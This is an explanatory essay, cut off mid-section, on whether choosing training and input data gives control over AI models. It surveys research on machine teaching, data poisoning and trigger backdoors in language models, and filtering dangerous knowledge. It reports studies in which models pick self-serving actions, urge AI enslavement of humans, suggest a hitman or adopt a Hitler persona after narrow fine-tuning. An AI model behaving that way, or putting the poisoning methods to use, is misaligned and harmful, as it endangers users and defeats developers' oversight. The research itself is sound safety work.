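# Whether Control of Training and Decision Data Amounts to Control of an AI System

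## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data. Developers choose a learning method and training examples, and a computer uses them to set the numbers, often billions, that turn a model's inputs into outputs. Nobody writes the rules the finished system follows, and for large systems nobody can fully state them afterwards. Some researchers think this matters less than it seems, because developers choose the data a system learns from and can often choose the data it receives when it runs. If those two choices determine what the system does, whoever makes them controls it, even without understanding how it works.

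The claim is attractive partly because anyone can open a file of examples and read some of it, whereas a file of model weights is pages of decimals. But "control through data" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires a few terms and a simple example.

### A model that decides loan applications

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide loan applications. It gathers records of 200,000 past loans. Each record holds what the bank knew about the applicant at the time (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. These records are the training data, the examples from which the model learns.

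The model is a fixed set of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. It uses the weights to multiply and add an applicant's figures, producing a probability of repayment. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, contrasts ordinary software, which programmers build from hand-written instructions, with deep learning models, which stack such calculations in many layers and learn patterns from examples that no programmer coded.

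Each correction is a gradient update. The model predicts the outcome of a past loan, and the training software measures how far the prediction was from the actual outcome. For each weight, the software calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Geoffrey Hinton described the procedure similarly in an early paper on networks of neuron-like units.

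A toy model of loan repayment has two weights, 0.2 on income and −0.1 on debt. An applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 2, both in tens of thousands, so the weighted sum is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. The logistic function, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, converts this into a 60% chance of repayment. The borrower in fact defaulted. One update on this record, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the income weight to about 0.02 and the debt weight to about −0.22, and the model now gives the same applicant a 41% chance. Both weights moved, although income may have had nothing to do with the default. The size of the move depended on how wrong the prediction was, and therefore on the weights before the update, so the same record would have had a different effect on a different model.

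After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model's decision data are everything it receives when it produces an output, here the figures on a new application. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and "input data" as the data a system receives or acquires and bases an output on. The model's decision procedure is the computation inside the trained model that leads from decision data to output. These terms also apply to a language model. Its training data are mostly large collections of text, and its decision data are the prompt and any retrieved documents or tool results. Its output is a set of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Software picks one word or fragment, then runs the model again.

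### Two formulas

Researchers who study the effect of data on models commonly treat training as a function that takes in data and returns weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides machine learning into choosing training data, applying a learning algorithm to them and evaluating the resulting model, and tries to predict the evaluation directly from the choice of data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework and puts every other aspect of training inside the function, including the architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) and the schedule of step sizes. It also fixes every source of randomness, so that the same data always give the same weights.

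That is a sensible convention for people who want to isolate the effect of data. For a question about control it conceals too much, so it helps to bring the other ingredients out and give each a letter:

weights = A(D, c, s)

D is the training data, c is the developer's other choices (architecture, learning rule and starting model), and s is chance. A is the training process that combines all three.

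A single gradient update already involves all of them. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the rule as a formula, which in words comes to this:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over a batch of examples

The gradients, meaning the direction and size of each weight's effect on the error, come from examples in D. The step size and the formula for measuring error are part of c. Chance enters through the old weights, which trace back to a random starting point, and through the random selection of examples for this batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat a training run, one complete execution of the process, as a single sample from a distribution of possible models. The dataset shapes that distribution. On this description, a developer who fixes D and c fixes the probabilities of the possible models, but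 not which one a given run will produce.

The starting weights, which are part of c, may come from an earlier training run, A(D₀, c₀, s₀). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank that wanted a language model to read applications would therefore more likely fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of the bank's choosing. Another company would have selected the data for the earlier run, and the bank may never see it. Even if the bank chose all 200,000 of its own records, it would have chosen only a small fraction of the data used to train the model.

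A decision takes less to write down:

output = f(weights, x)

Here x is the decision data and f is the model's arithmetic. Combining the two formulas gives output = f(A(D, c, s), x). Every output therefore depends on D, c, s and x, and a person who controls all the data controls D and x.

### The claim as its proponents put it

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave one of the fullest statements of the argument in a 2023 essay for an online debate about pausing AI development. His worry was centralisation. He expected AI to favour large, rich organisations, partly because AIs would be so much easier to control than people are. People already influence one another by shaping what others see and hear, which Pope called prompting, and by shaping how they learn, which he called training. With an AI, he argued, both methods become far stronger. Developers have "complete control over an AI's sensory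 environment", and can try one prompt after another without the AI knowing. In training they control all of its data, assign the exact reward for each action and can test the result in millions of situations. Parents, schools and governments have nothing like it. (He listed a further method, direct modification of a system's cognition, which does not go through data at all.)

Pope also wrote that training data are "relatively easy to inspect for issues (as compared to weights)" and that tools exist for finding the training examples that contributed most to a harmful behaviour. He thought most choices of architecture and training settings made little difference to a system's values. In a reply to a commenter, he made the stronger claim that any values, wants or hostility an AI has must come from patterns in its training data, with a much smaller contribution from the built-in tendencies of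 the model and optimizer. On this view, developers who do not want a system that is able and inclined to escape should keep the data that would make it so out of training.

James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, argued that architecture, optimizer and training settings do not determine a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." He had then spent almost a year at OpenAI training generative models. He reported that image generators, once large enough, produced the same images even if their architectures were quite different, and whether they built up a picture piece by piece or by gradually removing noise. He thought the choices other than the dataset only help a model use computing power efficiently to approximate the data. On his view, a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset and not to a set of weights.

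The post is short and reports experience, not measurements, but its claim is fairly precise. Betker limited it to models with enough weights and enough training time. The claim concerns behaviour, so two models may have entirely different weights and still count as the same. In the notation above, f(A(D, c, s), x) would hardly change when c and s do, as long as those conditions hold. Anyone can test this by training several models on one dataset and comparing their behaviour. Betker did not discuss decision data, and he did not argue that people can get whatever behaviour they like by choosing a dataset, though Pope's argument requires something closer to that.

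In a follow-up essay with Nora Belrose, Pope repeated that developers have full control over an AI's sensory environment. Steven Byrnes (2023) objected in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that this may give developers little control over a system that can work things out without new input.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shares the premise about training data but takes a more guarded position. It argues that most current techniques for alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) work by shaping the training data, whether through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through training on human preferences. The paper calls this an indirect form of programming. Data shape the structures that develop inside the model, and those structures produce the behaviour. Because researchers understand neither link well, the paper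 reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Pope's. It concludes that data are the main way to influence a model's behaviour, but that using them safely requires understanding what happens inside the model.

### Three claims in one

At least three separate claims are in play.

1. Choosing the training data D fixes how the system behaves.
2. Choosing the decision data x fixes how the system behaves.
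3. Seeing D and x reveals the system's decision procedure.

For the training data D to fix the model's behaviour, the model would have to come out much the same under any sensible c and any s, on every application that matters, including ones unlike anything in the bank's records. Even that would show only that D determines behaviour, which is weaker than the bank controlling it. Someone who throws a die does not control the number, even though the throw determines it. To have control, the bank would also have to be able to start from the lending behaviour it wants and find a dataset that produces it. Ordinary practice is far from this. According to GenLaw, a project on generative AI and law, dataset creators know that the mix of sources affects what a model can do but mostly do not know specifically how, a separate experiment for each choice would cost too much, and many of the choices go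 unvalidated.

Decision data, by contrast, determines the output directly. Once the weights are fixed, nothing else remains in the formula except x and any random draw. The open questions are who supplies x and whether that person can predict the response. The AI Act distinguishes a provider, who develops a system, from a deployer, who uses it under their own authority. A software company could be the provider and hold D, while the bank, as deployer, designs the application form and decides which fields go into x. The applicant, who is neither provider nor deployer, fills in the form, including the income figure.

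So control always belongs to somebody in particular, which is largely why Pope and his critics disagree about jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to get behaviour that a developer tried to train out. Pope does not count jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control. In his view, the model follows whichever control technique someone applied last, so different people control it at different times. Sam Marks replied, in a comment under Byrnes's post, that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist output, whatever the input. If a user can get such output with a little pressure, Marks argued, the developer has failed to control the model, even if the user has succeeded.

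The claim about seeing is different because it concerns knowledge. People can choose data without seeing them. GenLaw explains that the creators of a large dataset first pick whole sources, then run automatic filters to remove unwanted items, and cannot look at everything that is left. MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images, which a person could view in about 17 hours at one per second. At that pace, the more than five billion captioned images in LAION-5B, the basis of many open image generators, would take over 150 years. People can also see data they did not choose, as when an auditor with a copy of the bank's records can read every line but cannot change the records.

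The third claim also requires more than being able to read the data. Suppose a regulator has all 200,000 records and one rejected application. If data reveal the decision procedure, the regulator should be able to work out from the records why the model rejected this applicant, such as because of the debts or because of a postcode that is a proxy for something the form never asked about. Having the weights isn't enough to answer that question. Byrnes points out that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights, but might still need decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it produced "apple" and not "banana" after some prompt. For the third claim to be true, the data would have to provide an explanation that the raw weights do not.

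None of the three claims implies the others. The bank might get the same lending behaviour every time it trains a model on its records, without knowing how the model reaches its decisions. A regulator might understand the model perfectly but have no say in its training or use.

### Steering a behaviour and controlling a system

The claim also depends on how much counts as control. Suppose the bank finds that its model turns down too many self-employed applicants. It adds 5,000 records of self-employed borrowers who repaid, retrains the model, and sees approvals for that group go up. The bank has changed one behaviour in the way it intended and confirmed the result on applications like those it already had.

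Control of the system also requires the ability to produce chosen behaviour reliably, including in situations that the training data did not contain. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set a similar standard when they write that AI training should ideally be a form of engineering, with enough control over the finished product in the environment where people will use it, even if that differs from the training environment. By that standard, the bank would have to know how the 5,000 new records affected the model's treatment of everyone who is not self-employed. It would also have to know how the model will treat applicants whose kind of job did not exist when the loans in its records were made, and how it will behave in a recession if those records all come from good years.

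## Steering a model by adding and removing training data

To control its model rather than correct one fault at a time, the bank would have to start from the lending rule it wants and work out which training data would produce it. People can do this for some simple learning algorithms, and a small branch of computer science called machine teaching studies how.

### Teaching a known learner

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, described a teacher who knows what a machine should learn but may convey it only through examples, never by handing over the parameters. Ordinary machine learning starts with a dataset and searches for a model. Machine teaching starts with the model and searches for a dataset. In the notation weights = A(D, c, s), the teacher knows c and s, has a target for the weights, and solves for D. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018),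 in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the task as a minimisation:

choose D to minimise: distance between learned model and target + price per example × number of examples

The second term makes the teacher look for the smallest dataset that does the job.

In their opening example, put in the bank's terms, every applicant has a score between 0 and 1, and the bank wants a model that approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5 and rejects everyone else. The learner considers only rules with a single threshold, and it is consistent, meaning that it always picks a threshold that fits all its examples. If the examples arrive at random, it takes about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner that can query the correct decision for any score can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples,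 a rejection at 0.49 and an approval at 0.51. Every threshold that fits both lies between them, so the model is right about every applicant outside that gap. Moving the two examples to 0.4999 and 0.5001 makes the gap a hundred times narrower without requiring any more examples.

In this simplified setting, the claim about data is true. The starting point and the order of the examples make no difference outside the gap. Nobody has to look inside the model, and the model behaves as intended on scores that were absent from its training data.

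If the learner can also choose intervals, it can approve only applicants who score between a lower and an upper limit. The same two examples still place the lower limit between 0.49 and 0.51, but the upper limit can lie anywhere from 0.51 to 1. A rule that approves everyone above 0.5 fits them, and so does one that approves only scores between 0.50 and 0.52 and rejects the bank's best applicants. A third example, an approval at 1, solves the problem, because an interval that contains 0.51 and 1 also contains everything in between. If the learner can combine two intervals, though, it can leave a gap between those two approvals, and if it can use any number of intervals, no finite set of examples rules out every gap. The effect of the same examples therefore depends on which rules the learner can choose, and a teacher who doesn't know those rules can't predict it.

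Zhu and colleagues show the same dependence with a straight line through the origin, where the teacher wants the learner to fit a slope of 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one point at (1, 1) is enough. Ridge regression, a variant that shrinks its estimates towards zero, gets a slope of only 1/2 from that point if its shrinkage penalty is 1, so the teacher has to supply (1, 2) instead. If the penalty is 2, (1, 2) produces a slope of only 2/3. Zhu and colleagues compare the dataset to a coded message and the learning algorithm to the decoder. A teacher who is unsure of the penalty cannot convey the exact slope with any finite dataset, although testing the learner's predictions along the way and estimating the penalty from them may help. In general, one dataset also cannot perfectly teach several different learners.

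For a learner that makes gradient updates, a fully informed teacher knows the starting weights, the formula for measuring error and the step size. The developer of a large language model has all of these on file, but solving for the dataset D is difficult. Even simple teaching problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them efficiently in every case. The developer can instead treat the learner as a black box, training it on one dataset, measuring the result and then trying another. This works without any theory of the learner, but every attempt requires a training run.

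### Targets that data cannot reach

The search also presupposes that a suitable dataset exists. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when it does. Their protagonist is an attacker who can add examples to somebody else's dataset, a practice known as data poisoning, and who wants training to end at one particular set of weights. Training can settle only where the average gradient is zero, so that the examples pulling a weight up balance those pulling it down. The attacker therefore needs added examples that cancel the pull of the clean ones:

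average gradient of clean data + ε × average gradient of added data = 0

Both gradients are measured at the target weights, and ε is the number of added examples per clean example.

Whether the added data can cancel the pull of the clean data depends on how hard one example can pull. In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, the pull grows without limit as the example gets further from the line. A few extreme records can outweigh any amount of honest data, so an attacker can reach any target with an arbitrarily small share of the dataset. In logistic models, such as the toy loan model with two weights, the added examples have to pull outwards, away from zero, to hold the weights at the target, and their pull in that direction cannot exceed about 0.28 on the scale that Lu and colleagues use. The attacker therefore needs a minimum quantity of added data, about 3.6 times the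 strength with which the clean data pull the other way. Lu and colleagues can calculate this minimum without training anything. Below it, no added data will produce the target, however it is designed. In a toy problem with two weights, the attack took a model from perfect accuracy to zero only when the quantity reached this threshold.

Even a person who writes the entire dataset may be unable to produce some target models. One example is a logistic model trained with a penalty on large weights. The examples can push the weights outward only so hard, while the penalty pushes back harder as the weights grow, so no dataset can keep them beyond a certain size. The developer rules out those models by choosing the penalty, which is part of c.

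Lu and colleagues directly corrupted the weights of image classifiers, lowering accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points, and then estimated how much poisoned data training would need to produce the same weights. The estimates ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 times the size of the clean dataset. The amount they can prove necessary is smaller, by a factor of about four for most of the classifiers and eleven for one. For neural networks, the threshold is only a necessary condition, so an attacker who exceeds it may still fail.

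These numbers understate how much control data gives, because they apply to reaching one exact set of weights, which is an unusual goal. Doing roughly similar damage took much less poisoned data. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, the target weights lowered accuracy by about 25 points, and poisoned data equal to only 10% of the clean set already lowered it by 20. A developer who picks the whole dataset also has no clean data to counteract. And someone who wants a model to do one specific thing can accept any of the many sets of weights that do it.

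### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text it takes to implant a behaviour in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents of their own into the training text. Each planted document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. This kind of hidden conditional behaviour is called a backdoor.

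The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The test measured how much perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly broken, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in all the models trained with 250 or 500 planted documents.

The amount of clean text mattered surprisingly little. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect large models because even a small percentage of their training text is more than anyone could plausibly plant. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to poison both a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion, though they made up only 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's. Souly and colleagues found the same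 pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This is strong evidence that people can steer a model through data. The experimenters chose a behaviour, wrote data for it without knowing how the finished models would work inside, and produced it at each model size with three different seeds. The behaviour was crude, however, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated ones need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German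 weakened as training continued on clean text only.

But the experimenters were playing an outsider. In this scenario, the developer chose more than 99.99% of the training text and still did not control what the model did when the trigger appeared. The developer would probably not notice the problem, because the model behaves normally in tests that lack the trigger.

Pope's premise that developers control all of an AI's training data is true in the sense that they choose which files go in, but they write very few of those files. Most of the text comes from the public web, where strangers post it and some strangers can change it after a developer has decided to trust the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open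 training dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model. The developer has an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then search both the dataset and the trained model for signs of them.

Outsiders can also affect a model without hiding anything. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*) examines what happens when a government shapes a large part of the text in a language. Its six studies, with China as the main case, include an analysis of state-coordinated media in open training datasets, pretraining experiments, audits of commercial models and a comparison of countries. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions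 in English. Models also took a more pro-government tone in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

Waight and colleagues call the comparison of countries correlational. Countries and their languages differ in many ways besides press freedom, and private citizens in a censored country may also write more favourably about their government. The pretraining experiments are important because the researchers decide what text the model gets. Waight and colleagues conclude that states and other powerful institutions now have a stronger incentive to use their power over the media to shape what models produce. A ministry that fills the web with its own articles can't count on any particular answer from any particular model, so it has influence more than control. The developer could leave the ministry's articles out, but would first have to recognise them, including those reprinted on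 other sites.

### Removing knowledge

Developers can choose what to leave out of the training data, and Pope relied on this to keep a system from becoming able and inclined to escape. Omitting data affects ability and inclination differently, and the evidence that it works is stronger for ability.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that know little about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They replaced these with other text so that all the models had the same amount of training. They tested the models with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. They had to clean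 up the questions first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%.

When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, applied after the main training, tend to fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid a competing safeguard, did not restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect good data on the filtered subject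 to be harder to obtain than computing power.

Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each one. The filtered models answered well, using facts they had not learned in training. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. In the formula output = f(weights, x), the user had supplied through x the knowledge that the developer had removed from the weights. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. It blocked this method, but failed when attackers combined the supplied passages with hostile fine-tuning.

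Deleting true information had helped, so O'Brien and colleagues tested in the same study whether adding false information would help more. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors in them and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They had a plausible reason to expect lower scores on the test, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text, even when wrong, made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

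Deleting whole documents also discards useful text when only a sentence is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank symbol replaced them.

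The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and the filter became more effective as they grew. A model trained on unfiltered text could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model using about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. Their answers about ordinary health problems used medical words but hardly ever put them together correctly. For example, one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

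Rathi and Radford also tested the old worry that a model must know a subject in order to refuse to discuss it. They fine-tuned the models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The models that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing health questions about twice as often without starting to refuse other requests. The models filtered by document refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it trained on from words it did not. It can't make finer distinctions among the words it did not train on, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not get them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

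Filtering depends on finding the right tokens. When Rathi and Radford added errors to the classifier's labels, the filter's effect fell steeply, although they could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models. The classifier also detects text *about* medicine, while the aim is to remove text that makes a model *good at* medicine. The two usually coincide, but GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered French phrases in otherwise English documents. Data can even pass on a trait without any recognisable trace of it in the text, which no topic filter would catch. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that much larger models will learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Their results so far suggest otherwise, but they come from small models.

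### Changing a model's inclinations

A disposition, unlike a fact about a virus, doesn't come from a small, recognisable set of documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) examines the large amount of writing in which AI systems lie, scheme and seize power as one possible source of bad dispositions. A model that learns from such text how an AI behaves may behave the same way when told that it is an AI.

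The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data that differed in its text about AI. One model had ordinary web text. Another had the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. The remaining two had the ordinary text plus a supplement, about 1% of the total, of synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one supplement and well in the other. The test put each model in the position of an AI assistant choosing between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action, first on questions with matching synthetic documents and then on questions without them.

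| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the bad examples helped, and adding good ones helped far more. This counts against the advice to keep harmful text out, but it supports the broader idea that developers can shape a model's inclinations by choosing its data. The second column of figures is more informative, because the supplements contained thousands of documents for each question in the first, which comes close to giving the model the answers. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model bad inclinations. Indifference is a much less likely explanation for the 6%. Still, these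 were fairly weak models choosing between two written options, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version.

The effect outlasted further training. All four models went through the same later stages, in which they learned from sample conversations and from pairs of better and worse answers. When then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, and the one pretrained on ordinary text 34%. A developer need not start from scratch, because adding the good examples only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining brought most of the benefit. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It also did not protect the models against the broad bad behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

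The model trained on stories of bad AIs was the worst of the four before the later training. Afterwards it chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, a result that would have been hard to predict from its data. Tice and colleagues think that heavy exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, and they cite an earlier experiment with toxic language.

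*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiment. The researchers trained language models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. As expected, the added posts made the raw models more toxic. On prompts designed to provoke abuse, the average toxicity of their output rose from 41 out of 100 with clean data to 50 with 10% from 4chan. The researchers then trained the models to prefer better answers, which lowered the score to 39 for the model with clean data and 27 for the one with 10% from 4chan. Steering the models directly, by nudging their internal activity away from toxicity as they wrote, produced a larger gap in the same direction. With ordinary fine-tuning on sample conversations, the gap was under two points,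 so the benefit depends a good deal on which correction is used afterwards.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to the models' internal representations. Training on plenty of abusive text gives a model a more distinct representation of abuse, so later training can suppress abuse without disturbing much else. If the training data contains hardly any, the model's representation of abuse is mixed up with those of other things. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filter worked well, speculate that this holds for tendencies such as toxicity but not for precise knowledge, because such knowledge comes from a small number of documents. This fits these experiments, but Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better after medical data was removed from their training.

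Nobody can judge a pretraining dataset without knowing what training will follow it. A developer who looked only at the raw models would remove the 4chan posts and end up with a more toxic product after preference training. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, the best proportion of 4chan posts was around 10%, and the advantage began to shrink beyond that. They found this figure by training models on six mixtures, twice each, not from a formula, and they advise developers to experiment to find the proportion for their own models.

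## What models learn beyond the content of their data

In the experiments so far, training data mostly changed the behaviour it was about, though not always in the expected direction. Posts from an abusive forum affected how abusive a model was, and stories about AIs affected how a model behaved as an AI. Training can also change behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. A developer chooses the examples, but the model must derive a general rule from them to handle new inputs, and any set of examples fits many rules.

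Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model on several thousand letters to customers, each with a fee hidden in the small print. The model could reproduce the letters by following the rule "hide fees in letters", but it could do so just as well by following "mislead customers" or "write as a dishonest person would". These rules lead to different answers when a customer asks the model whether to see a doctor about chest pain, and the letters don't determine which rule the model will follow then.

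### Why training can prefer the broader rule

Rules that fit the data about equally well may still not be equally likely to come out of training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw here on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. It describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and judges each by how well it fits the data. For this learner every candidate solution has a cost, and solutions with a lower cost are more probable:

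cost ≈ number of examples × average error + complexity × log(number of examples)

A solution counts as simple if many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Suppose a narrow rule, hiding fees only in letters, has an average error 0.01 lower than a broad rule of general dishonesty, but a complexity 10 higher. With 6,000 letters, the narrow rule's total error is 60 lower but its complexity penalty is 87 higher, so the learner selects the broad rule. With 20,000 letters, its total error is 200 lower and its penalty is 99 higher, so the learner selects the narrow rule.

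Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that this extends to real networks, which learn by gradient updates. If it does, a network can use a simple, unintended solution for part of training even when the data favour the intended one.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known case of a model learning a much broader rule than its examples showed comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, none of which mentioned security, and each response consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. In one example, a user asked for a function to copy a file, and the code copied the file but also gave everyone on the computer permission to change it.

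The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one, as expected, did so more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone who feels bored might try. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and another check removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. These answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

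To find out what in the data was responsible, the researchers trained several comparison models. Training on secure code in response to the same requests did not produce the effect. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, which made it compliant but not malicious. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, although it had learned to produce the same responses. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

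They also found the effect in a model that had never had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the effect does not depend on that training. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not preserve the coding behaviour without the rest, because the two were too closely intertwined.

A later test weakened the result about legitimate requests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the version with legitimate requests. On the standard questions, these models were almost never misaligned, as before. When the researchers phrased the same questions as requests for class materials, the misalignment rate was 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either phrasing. So the changed requests did not fully prevent the misalignment in GPT-4.1, though the corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

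### Harmless examples

Every response in the insecure-code dataset has something wrong with it, so a careful reader might at least be suspicious. But training on harmless responses can affect a model in a similar way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

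*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Jan Betley and others, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that combined individually harmless facts. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the dataset contained 90 answers to personal questions, such as Wagner for favourite composer, that each matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The other 3,000 or so examples were ordinary. The personal questions shared a formatting instruction, and GPT-4.1 learned to take on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when that instruction was present, but behaved normally otherwise. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on this dataset gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time.

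Checking the 90 examples one at a time would have given no reason to remove any of them. Someone who read them all together could guess whom they described, but it is less obvious that a model trained on them would adopt that persona, including attitudes that none of the answers expressed.

### The same examples with a different instruction

If a model learns the wrong rule because that rule fits the examples, a developer can try to change which rule the model needs in order to fit them. Tan and colleagues do this with a technique they call inoculation prompting, in which they leave the examples unchanged and add an instruction to show the unwanted trait.

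In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals, even on other subjects. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed the sentence for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

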